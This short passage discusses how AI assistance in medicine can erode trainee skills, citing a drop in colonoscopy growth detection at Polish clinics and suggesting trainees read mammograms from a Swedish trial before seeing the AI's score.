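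AI can teach trainees, but it can also take away the practice they need. After doctors at four Polish clinics started using AI to help them spot growths during colonoscopies, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 percent before. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused part of the fall. Heidari and Mohseni recommend that beginners learn each skill without AI until they are competent. The 48,000 readings that radiologists avoided in the Swedish trial could have given trainees practice, so a hospital that adopts the system may want to have trainees read some of those mammograms anyway, before they see the AI's score.
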